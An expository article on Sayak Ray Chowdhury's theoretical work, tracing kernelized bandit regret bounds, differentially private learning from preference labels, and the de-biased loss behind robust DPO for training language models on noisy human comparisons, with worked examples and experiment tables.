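# Sayak Ray Chowdhury's work on robust preference alignment under noisy feedback

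## From bandit theory to human comparisons, 2017 to 2021

Sayak Ray Chowdhury is a machine learning theorist and an assistant professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, he is best known for a method of training language models on human judgements when some of the judgements are wrong, published as *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). Chatbot developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the preferred answers, but people sometimes choose wrongly. Chowdhury proves how much damage a given amount of error can do. Such proofs hold only under stated assumptions about the data, and he has spent a good part of his career studying what happens when those assumptions fail.

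He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Jadavpur University in Kolkata in 2012 and a master's from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore in 2015. He stayed at IISc for a PhD under Aditya Gopalan, with a Google fellowship from 2017. His thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Large and Structured Environments*, is dated July 2021, but he defended it in March 2022, which is probably why IIT Kanpur lists the degree under 2021 and the Indian National Academy of Engineering under 2022. By then he was a postdoctoral fellow at Boston University. From 2022 to 2024 he worked with Nagarajan Natarajan at Microsoft Research India, where he turned to language models, before moving to IIT Kanpur. His only known positions on AI risk and governance are those he argues in his papers. His 2025 lectures on alignment also appear to have been technical, as they were titled "Large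 Language Model Alignment: Techniques, Data Issues and Solutions".

### Bandits, regret and the confidence ellipsoid

Chowdhury's early papers concern the multi-armed bandit, a simple model of learning by trial and error. A learner faces N options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the learner does not know. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees only its reward. The learner may miss a better arm by always pulling the one that looks best so far, but wastes rounds by trying them all.

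Regret measures the reward a learner loses by pulling worse arms. It is the sum, over T rounds, of the difference between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm the learner pulled. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays the same, but if it grows like √T, the average loss shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 rounds, for example, √T is 100, so the average loss per round is on the order of a hundredth.

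The usual remedy is optimism, as Chowdhury (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Online Reinforcement Learning in Large and Structured Environments*. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / k) to each arm's observed average, where t is the round and k is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest total. Suppose that after 100 rounds arm A has an average of 0.6 from 80 pulls and arm B has an average of 0.5 from 20. The bonuses are about 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, whose average is less certain because it comes from fewer pulls. The totals are then 0.94 and 1.18, so the algorithm pulls B. With N arms and T rounds, UCB's regret is of order √(NT), which is poor when there are millions of arms.

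Linear bandits remove the dependence on the number of arms by giving the arms a common structure. Each arm has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every arm. Pulling one arm therefore gives information about the others. The learner estimates the weights by least squares and draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate, containing the weight vectors still compatible with the data at a chosen level of confidence. Each pull shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction of that arm's features. If a news site has varied the amount of sport in its articles but never their length, its ellipsoid will be narrow along the sport axis and wide along the length axis. To choose an arm, the optimistic learner takes the one with the highest reward under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid. Regret falls to roughly d√T, which does not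 depend on N. Several of Chowdhury's later guarantees for preference data also measure error direction by direction, with comparisons in place of pulls.

### A smooth function over infinitely many options

Linearity is a strong assumption, and Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with smoothness in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017). The options now form a continuous set, such as all settings of a neural network's learning rate and layer sizes, and the average reward is an unknown function f over that set. A kernel, which scores how similar two options are, defines smoothness. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that f has a norm of at most B in the space of functions the kernel generates, which limits how sharply average rewards can differ between similar options.

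The learner estimates f with Gaussian process regression, which gives a best guess μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a) for each option a. The uncertainty is small near options the learner has tried and large far from them. The Gaussian process is only a tool for designing the algorithm. The true f is a fixed function rather than a random draw, and the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R.

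The first of the paper's two algorithms, IGP-UCB, picks the option with the highest μ(a) + w·σ(a), where

w = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate, and γ is the maximum information gain, the largest reduction in uncertainty about f that the learner could have achieved with the same number of observations. The "I" in the name stands for "improved". The earlier GP-UCB algorithm, from Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues, used the width √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)). With B and R equal to 1, γ equal to 10, δ equal to 0.1 and t equal to 1,000, the old formula gives about 1,530 and the new one about 6. An interval 250 times too wide makes the learner keep trying options that the data have already ruled out.

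GP-TS, the second algorithm, is a version of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The learner draws one random function from the current posterior, widened by roughly the same w, and plays the option that maximizes that function. This random draw replaces the bonus. The drawn function is sometimes high in uncertain regions, so the learner explores them.

Both algorithms depend on a new inequality. Standard error bars assume that the choice of measurement points does not depend on the noise. A bandit learner's choices do depend on it, because a lucky reward in one round changes where the learner samples in the next. In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári had handled this for linear bandits with a self-normalized bound, which measures the accumulated noise relative to how much data the learner has gathered in each direction. Their bound depends on the number of features,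 which can be infinite for a smooth function over a continuum. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a version without that number. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, the normalized squared noise stays below 2R² ln(√det(I + K)/δ), where K is the table of kernel similarities between the options tried so far (the formula needs K to be invertible, and a small correction covers the other case).

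The proof takes any fixed function g and combines it with the noise to form a quantity whose expected value never exceeds 1, however the learner chooses its points. Averaging that quantity over random functions g drawn from a Gaussian process produces the determinant. The average still has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A stopping-time argument extends the bound to all rounds simultaneously.

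The inequality implies that f(a) lies within w·σ(a) of μ(a) for every option in every round, so an optimistic choice of a adds at most 2w·σ(a) to the regret. The uncertainties at the chosen options sum to at most order √(γT), and w is of order √γ. Total regret is therefore at most of order γ√T, which improves the earlier bound for GP-UCB by a factor of (ln T)^1.5. The bound for GP-TS is worse by about √d, but it was the first such bound for Thompson sampling over an infinite set of options with no parametric model.

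IGP-UCB had the lowest regret of the methods compared in simulations of 30,000 rounds on test functions that satisfied the smoothness assumption. But on temperature readings from 54 sensors in a Berkeley laboratory, it tied with GP-UCB, and GP-TS beat both. On two standard benchmark functions, where the kernel did not match the function, older heuristics did better. Chowdhury and Gopalan conjectured that their own methods are less robust to the choice of kernel.

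The strength of the γ√T regret bound depends on how fast γ grows with T. For the very smooth functions of the squared exponential kernel, γ grows only like a power of ln T, so the bound is close to √T. For the rougher functions of the Matérn kernel, γ grows like a power of T. (The 2017 text describes the growth as polylogarithmic for both, which its own Matérn formula contradicts.) With two-dimensional options and a Matérn smoothness of 2.5, the estimate of γ available in 2017 gives a regret bound of T^1.05, which is more than the learner could lose by choosing badly in every round. In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) formally posed the question of whether this failure is due to the algorithms or the proofs.

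The failure to guarantee sublinear regret seems to lie mostly in the proofs. Better estimates of γ alone lower the exponent in this example to 0.79. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) reports the best bound now known for GP-UCB, which gives 0.72, and *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) quotes a lower limit of 0.64 for any algorithm. If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, GP-UCB's regret grows at a rate of about √T for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, as Iwazaki (2025) proved in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*.

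The 2017 inequality has held up better than the regret bound. In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that its √γ term cannot be reduced across all kernels. They constructed a kernel on a two-dimensional domain and a sampling rule that reacts to the noise, making the estimate at one preselected point wrong by on the order of √γ times its stated uncertainty more than half the time. The extra width is therefore needed because past noise can influence future sampling, and algorithms that collect data in batches can avoid it. Whether it is also unavoidable for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, the ones people use, remains open.

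### When the assumptions about the data fail

Two other papers from the PhD years are closer in spirit to the later alignment work. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear rewards has regret proportional to T on some problem in which a single arm breaks the linear pattern. Such an algorithm rarely tries arms that the linear model rates as poor, so it does not detect when one of them is the best. Their own algorithm first tests for linearity and switches to plain UCB if the test fails, but it works only when the deviation is spread over many arms. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) credits them with the first study of the problem.

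In *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019) dropped the assumption of light-tailed noise, since network delays and price movements produce extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would. When rewards have finite variance, setting any reward above a slowly rising threshold to zero gives regret of about T^0.75 over T rounds under the squared exponential kernel. Truncating separately in each direction of an approximate feature space reduces this to about √T, which matches the lower bound for that kernel up to logarithmic factors.

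### Learning from comparisons

In a bandit problem, the reward is a number. Nobody can measure the quality of a paragraph that directly, and people who score answers from 1 to 10 use the scale differently. They find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the one the annotator preferred.

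To get from labels back to rewards, one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the uncertainty σ(a) above. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and annotators prefer A with probability 0.73. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. The model treats preferences as random, so even a careful annotator who follows it exactly will prefer B, the worse response, 27% of the time in the first example.

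Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such data in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, by choosing the parameters that maximise the probability of the observed labels under BTL. They then train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule for choosing responses, to score well on that reward model. During this second stage, a penalty with strength β limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, the fine-tuned model that training starts from. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

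Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. The second stage of RLHF has a known solution: the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. That log ratio is the response's implicit reward. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the leftover term cancels, and no reward model remains to be fitted. All that matters is the margin,

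x = β × (implicit reward of the response labelled better − implicit reward of the response labelled worse),

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(x). The argument takes for granted that the policy can represent the ideal solution, an assumption Chowdhury came back to in 2025.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin x is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The margin becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.139, and the loss drops to 0.626. If the annotator had chosen the other response by mistake, the same change in the policy would raise the loss to 0.765, and training would push the policy the other way. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−x), which is 0.05 when the policy strongly favours the response labelled as better (x = 3) and 0.95 when it strongly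 favours the other (x = −3). Wrong labels therefore affect training more than right ones once the model has learned something, because a well-trained model's margins are lowest on mislabelled pairs.

Preference labels can be unreliable for several reasons. A tired annotator may misclick, or miss a false claim in a fluent answer. Labels can also be ambiguous, when two responses are about equally good and the choice between them is close to random. Chowdhury and colleagues count both errors and ambiguity as noise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead distinguish pairs in the wrong order from data points that are themselves of low quality; relabelling would help only with the former. People's preferences also differ. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists region, demography and social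 trends among the reasons why a model's users may not share the preferences of the people who labelled its training data. In such cases, neither label is a mistake, and no single hidden reward fits everyone.

Chowdhury's noise-correcting methods need the flip rate, q, which is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Disagreement between annotators is easy to measure, but it can differ greatly from q. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, its labellers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. If every pair had a reward difference of about 1.6, two annotators who followed the BTL model perfectly and never misclicked would also disagree 27% of the time, even though q would be zero.

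## Private learning and the de-biased loss, 2021 to 2023

Chowdhury worked on private learning from 2021 to 2023, mostly with Xingyu Zhou of Wayne State University, and the loss function he later used to make DPO robust comes from that work. Randomly flipping preference labels protects annotators' privacy, because nobody who reads a label can be sure what the annotator really preferred. A designer who flips labels on purpose knows the flip rate q exactly, whereas an annotator's error rate is hard to measure.

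### Differential privacy and whom to trust

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about one person. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A randomized algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

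The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. At ε = 1, the probability can nearly triple. If an observer initially thinks a person is equally likely to have answered yes or no, the output at ε = 1 can make the observer at most 73% sure of either answer. A looser version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which permits rare failures.

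Differential privacy comes in several versions, depending on whom people trust with their raw data. In the central model, they give it to a server, which adds noise to whatever it releases. In the local model, they trust nobody, and each person randomizes their own data before sending it. The shuffle model lies in between. People add a little noise and send their messages to a trusted shuffler, which mixes a batch before passing it to the server. Since the server cannot tell who sent which message, each message needs less noise than in the local model.

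### What privacy costs a sequential learner

In *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits*, Chowdhury and Zhou (2022) worked out how much privacy protection reduces the performance of a learner such as a medical app that recommends treatments. Before each recommendation, the app receives a context, such as the patient's age and medical history. The average outcome is a linear function of features of the context and the treatment. Contexts and outcomes are both sensitive. To estimate the function's weights and compute a confidence ellipsoid around them, the server needs only two running sums, one built from the features and one from the features multiplied by the outcomes. The privacy noise is added to these sums.

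Up to logarithmic factors and the number of features, the regret over T rounds is at most about B + √T + √(sT), where B is the number of patients in a batch and s is the standard deviation of the total noise in the sums. The B term arises because the server updates its estimate only when a batch ends. In the local model, every patient adds separate noise, so s grows like √T and the regret like T^(3/4). A trusted server can keep s almost constant, so the regret grows like √T, as it would without privacy. Shuffling lets each patient add √B times less noise than in the local model. Larger batches therefore reduce the noise but lengthen the wait between updates, and the two effects balance at B = T^(3/5).

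| Trust model | Total noise s | Regret rate | Rate at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1/ε | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Shuffle | √(T/B)/ε | T^(3/5) | 4,000 |
| Local | √T/ε | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

In simulations with 100 arms and 20,000 rounds, the shuffle algorithms' regret fell between the other two at privacy budgets of 0.2, 1 and 10. The regret bounds assume that each patient appears only once. If patients can return in up to T^(1/3) rounds or batches, the algorithms need more noise, and the bounds for the shuffle and central models both become T^(2/3), so trusting the server no longer improves the bound.

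Chowdhury and Zhou left open whether any privacy model stricter than the central model allows √T regret. Li, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2024), in *On the Optimal Regret of Locally Private Linear Contextual Bandit*, have since proved a √T bound for the local model. This bound settles the question if it also covers contexts chosen by an adversary, which Chowdhury and Zhou's 2022 setting allows.

The price of privacy varies with the learning problem. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, treated problems in which an action also changes the user's situation, as a treatment changes a patient's health. With a trusted server, privacy adds a term that hardly grows with T to a regret of order √T, while local privacy adds a term of order √T/ε. (The central guarantee here exempts the recommendations a user receives personally, because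 advice tailored to a patient inevitably depends on that patient's data.)

In *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Zhou (2022) matched the central model's regret for ordinary bandits without a trusted server. Each user adds a small share of noise, and a secure protocol reveals only batch totals. In each total, the shares add up to the noise a trusted server would have used.

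*DP-NCB* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) combines privacy with fairness between users by measuring performance as the geometric mean of their expected rewards. For two patients with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. The algorithm's regret under this stricter measure still matches the best possible rate for ordinary regret, up to logarithmic factors.

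### Protecting the label

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, applied these ideas to the reward models used in RLHF. They protect only the label of each preference pair because, they argue, the prompts and responses usually come from a public dataset, so the annotator's choice is the only personal information. Protecting only the labels also adds less error. In the central model, the privacy term in their lower bound on squared error grows with the number of features d, whereas the term grew with d² in earlier work that also protected the features.

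The assumption is reasonable for hired annotators but weak when companies train on their users' conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing Parkinson's medication. Hiding only which answer the engineer preferred would still expose the diagnosis, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record.

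Label privacy also treats each label separately, although one annotator may supply hundreds. If a privacy budget of 1 covers 100 labels from the same person, an even split gives each label 0.01, which requires flipping 49.75% of them. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) derives an error for label flipping that grows with the square root of the number of labels per person.

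The flipping procedure is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. It reverses each label with probability

q = 1/(1 + e^ε)

and otherwise leaves it alone. Any recorded label then has probability 1 − q under one true preference and q under the other. The ratio of the two is exactly e^ε, as the definition of privacy requires. A budget of 3 means flipping 4.7% of labels, a budget of 1 means 27%, and a budget of 0.1 means 47.5%, which is close to tossing a coin.

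### Why the ordinary likelihood caused trouble

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that labels follow the BTL model before randomization and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the activations in the last layer of a language model. The learner must estimate the weights. L is the maximum length of a feature vector and B (no longer a batch size) is the maximum length of the weight vector, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

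The obvious method is maximum likelihood with the flips included in the label probabilities. If x is the model's reward difference in favour of the response recorded as better, the recorded label has probability (1 − q)σ(x) + qσ(−x). This never falls below q, however negative x is, so the loss levels off at a maximum, which is about 1.61 when q = 0.2. A loss with such a maximum is not convex (bowl-shaped), and the 2023 proof uses convexity to infer from a low loss that the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

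Chowdhury and colleagues could therefore guarantee results for maximum likelihood only when ε exceeds 2LB. This condition allows flip rates up to 12% when LB = 1, but only up to 0.25% when LB = 3, which provides almost no privacy.

### Deriving the de-biased loss

Their solution was a loss in which the flips cancel out on average. Let a be the ordinary loss on the true label and b the ordinary loss on the opposite label. The learner sees the true label with probability 1 − q and the opposite one with probability q, without knowing which it has seen. We want a corrected loss u for the true label and v for the opposite label such that the average is the clean loss a. The same formula must also work if the opposite label is the true one, which gives a second equation:

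(1 − q)u + qv = a

(1 − q)v + qu = b

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − q and the second by q, then subtracting, leaves (1 − 2q)u on the left-hand side. The solution is

u = [(1 − q)a − qb] / (1 − 2q),

and v is the same expression with a and b exchanged. In words, take 1 − q times the loss on the observed label, subtract q times the loss on the opposite label, and divide by 1 − 2q.

Suppose q is 0.2 and the model prefers the truly better response by a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a DPO margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 on the true label and 1.313 on the opposite one. The corrected loss is

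- (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6, or about −0.020, if the recorded label is correct;
- (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6, or about 1.647, if it is flipped.

Since 80% of labels are correct, the de-biased loss averages 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the clean loss. The ordinary loss would average 0.513 on the same data. A model trained with the ordinary loss would learn a reward difference of about 0.57 when the true difference is 1, because random flips make preferences look more evenly split than they are.

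The correction also solves the convexity problem. For the logistic loss −log σ(x), the loss on the opposite label is always exactly x higher than the loss on the observed one. Substituting this into the formula gives

corrected loss = −log σ(x) − qx/(1 − 2q),

which is the ordinary loss minus a straight line. Subtracting a line does not change a curve's curvature, so the corrected loss is convex for any q below one half, and therefore for any ε above zero. The line does make the loss fall without limit as x grows, but here the bounds on the features and weights keep x finite.

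Chowdhury's co-author Nagarajan Natarajan had published the correction a decade earlier in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), written with Dhillon and colleagues. The paper derives it for classification in general, allowing a different flip rate for each class. Natarajan and his colleagues showed that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels, as the logistic loss does. When they corrupted 40% of the training labels in one synthetic dataset, their methods classified more than 88% of cases correctly. They credit Guillaume Stempfel and Liva Ralaivola with proposing an unbiased loss of this kind in 2009 for one classifier, without a guarantee.

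The 2023 paper omits the division by 1 − 2q, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. It adds a bound on the error in the reward weights, whereas the 2013 results concern prediction accuracy.

### How much accuracy the flips cost

With n comparisons, the error of the de-biased estimate is at most of order

(1/γ) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n).

This measures error direction by direction, as the confidence ellipsoid does. The middle factor is the amount by which local privacy multiplies the error bound. Since q = 1/(1 + e^ε), we have 1 − 2q = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so the factor equals 1/(1 − 2q), which also appears in the corrected loss. At ε = 1 it is about 2.16. Because the error falls only with the square root of n, reaching the accuracy guaranteed for clean labels takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 20, and it takes about 400 times as many.

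A matching lower bound shows that no locally private method can improve on this dependence on ε, d and n. The remaining gap is the factor 1/γ, which equals 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB), or about 9.5 when LB is 1 and about 405 when LB is 3. Large reward differences are hard to estimate because the sigmoid is nearly flat there, so annotators are almost unanimous at a difference of 5 as well as at 6. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that a finer analysis could weaken the exponential dependence on LB, but left the question open.

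Privacy adds much less error in the central model. The server trains on the true labels and adds a single random term to the training loss, a technique called objective perturbation. The data's influence on the loss grows with n while the random term stays the same size, so the error from privacy shrinks like 1/n. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n and soon dominates. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons cuts the error from privacy tenfold in the central model but only about threefold in the local model. The upper and lower bounds for the central model differ by a factor of order d, even when L and B are constants, and the paper also does not close this gap.

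It is now doubtful that local privacy needed a new loss. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) proved that maximum likelihood with the flips built in reaches a near-optimal rate for every ε above zero, and they call the de-biased loss unnecessary. Xingyu Zhou had helped design that loss. The proof first shows that the model predicts the frequencies of the recorded labels well. Undoing the flips magnifies any remaining error by at most 1/(1 − 2q), and an accurate preference probability implies an accurate reward difference. This argument does not use convexity, and it shows that the 2LB threshold was a limit of the earlier proof. The de-biased loss still has a practical advantage in the linear model, since gradient descent on a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

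The same division by 1 − 2q makes private data more vulnerable to tampering. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, showed that an adversary who changes labels after randomization is harder to deal with than one who changes them before. In the sharper bounds of Weng and colleagues, corrupting a fraction α of labels before randomization adds an error proportional to α, while corrupting the same fraction afterwards adds an error proportional to α/(1 − 2q), which is 20 times as large at ε = 0.1.

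### Evidence from experiments

The experiments in the 2023 paper are small. Chowdhury and colleagues generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons from the BTL model with 3, 5 or 10 features, and repeated each run 100 times at privacy budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Errors fell as the samples grew. The non-private estimate was the most accurate, followed by the central and then the local one, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not tune the methods, and they describe the simulations as proof of concept. The synthetic data satisfied the paper's assumptions and no language model was involved, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work in a real chatbot.

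*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence from language models. It reports that PrivDPO, which adds calibrated randomness to DPO, performs comparably to ordinary DPO across several benchmarks and model families. PrivDPO too protects individual records, and the paper leaves for future work the protection of all the data one user contributes.

The derivation of the corrected loss doesn't depend on why a label was flipped. An annotator who misreads a random 27% of pairs produces the same distribution of labels as a careful annotator whose labels pass through randomized response at ε = 1, so the same correction applies, with the same factor of 2.16. But randomized response flips every label with the same probability, whereas people probably make more mistakes on difficult comparisons.

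## Robust DPO and its critics, 2024 to 2026

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury and colleagues modeled annotators' mistakes as randomized response. In their model, every label flips independently with the same probability q, which is below one half and known to the learner. Since the error rate of real annotators is unknown, they suggest trying several values of q and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses the de-biased loss from the privacy work, with the DPO margin x replacing the reward difference.

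### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, had proposed a simpler remedy in 2023. Conservative DPO (cDPO) gives weight 1 − q to the loss on the recorded label and weight q to the loss on the opposite label. Both this loss and rDPO's amount to the DPO loss plus a straight line, but the lines slope in opposite directions:

cDPO loss = −log σ(x) + qx

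rDPO loss = −log σ(x) − qx/(1 − 2q)

cDPO penalizes large margins. For a single recorded label, the loss is lowest where σ(x) = 1 − q, so at q = 0.1 training stops raising the margin once the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.9. Over many labels, this shrinks the margin too much, because the flips have already moved the recorded frequencies towards an even split and cDPO moves them again. In the earlier example, with a true reward difference of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the ordinary loss gives a difference of 0.57, cDPO gives 0.34, and rDPO recovers the true value.

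The two lines also change how strongly each pair pulls on the model. cDPO subtracts q from DPO's gradient weight, σ(−x), and rDPO adds q/(1 − 2q) to it. At q = 0.4 the weights are:

| Method | Model strongly favours the other response (x = −3) | Model undecided (x = 0) | Model strongly favours the recorded response (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
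| rDPO | 2.95 | 2.50 | 2.05 |

rDPO thus raises the margin on every recorded pair, including the flipped ones, and at this noise level it does so almost as hard when the model already fits the label as when it doesn't. It makes no attempt to find the wrong labels. It works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so across similar comparisons the pushes in the right direction win.

### What the theorem guarantees

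The main theorem bounds the suboptimality gap, which is the difference in true reward between the best policy and the learned one. With n preference pairs and d policy parameters, the gap is at most of order

r × √κ / (γβ(1 − 2q)) × √(d/n),

where r is the largest possible reward. The policy must be log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, up to a normalizing term. This would describe a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. The weights must also have bounded length.

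The factor κ measures coverage. It compares how much the features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the reference policy, which generated the responses. If the reference policy never writes a joke, the preference data can't show whether people like jokes, and κ is infinite.

The factor 1/γ, which also appears in the privacy bound, now grows exponentially with β. At β = 0.1, it is about 57 if no response's weighted sum exceeds 10 in absolute value, and about 485 million if the limit is 50. A very small β does not help either, because β also appears in the denominator.

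As with private labels, the bound for rDPO depends on noise only through the factor 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that a label is flipped. To match the guarantee of DPO with clean labels, rDPO therefore needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as much data. That is about 1.6 times as much at q = 0.1 and 25 times at q = 0.4, where 10,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to 400 clean ones. Setting q to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues present as the first such bound.

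The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales than for predicting how well a given model will do. Chowdhury and his coauthors expect κ to grow with the number of features, d. If it grows in proportion to d, the bound is of order d/√n. The final layer of gpt2-large, the smaller model in their experiments, has 1,280 features. With 10,000 pairs and every other constant set to 1, the bound is therefore about 13 times the largest possible reward, which is worse than any policy could do.

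The √(d/n) rate also requires the sampled pairs to vary in every feature direction. Otherwise the 2024 analysis adds a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Zhou and colleagues removed this term in their 2025 analysis of private and robust alignment. Both proofs add a small constant λ to the measured variation in each direction, which adds √λ to the error. Chowdhury and colleagues needed λ of order √(d/n), but Zhou and colleagues showed that d/n is enough (both up to logarithmic factors). The slow rate therefore came from the earlier proof, and removing it required no change to rDPO.

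Zhou and colleagues also considered an adversary who inspects the dataset and then chooses a fraction α of the labels to flip. Against this adversary, the bound for rDPO has a term of order √α that does not shrink with more data, because averaging over random flips cannot cancel deliberate ones.

For neural networks, the 2024 theorem leaves an error that does not vanish as the sample size n grows. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a 1/√n rate for general policy classes by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared loss. It codes each label as +1 or −1, divides it by 1 − 2q, where q is the flip rate, so that the flips cancel on average, and minimizes the squared distance between the result and the model's prediction. It also penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly, so the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy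 in the class. The class must still contain the ideal policy, and the bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The experiments are only a proof of concept.

### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. The aim was to write positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They gave gpt2-large the first 20 tokens of a review and generated four continuations, which made six pairs. They dropped pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. Of the remaining pairs, they used 10,000 for training, with labels flipped at random with q = 0.4, and kept 2,000 for evaluation. They compared rDPO with methods including IPO and SLiC, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions.

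| Method | Mean reward after 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The correction also works for the reward model in RLHF. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF's second stage, mean reward was 0.94 with a de-biased reward model, 0.87 with a conservative one and 0.78 with an ordinary one. Clean labels gave 0.99.

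These are large differences, but the task suited rDPO in two ways. The noise was the kind the method assumes, at a rate the experimenters had set. The classifier's labels were also certain before the flips, so the best policy was the most positive one. DPO's target preference probability was 0.6 and cDPO's was 0.52, which is almost indifference, so it is not surprising that cDPO did worse than DPO, which makes no correction.

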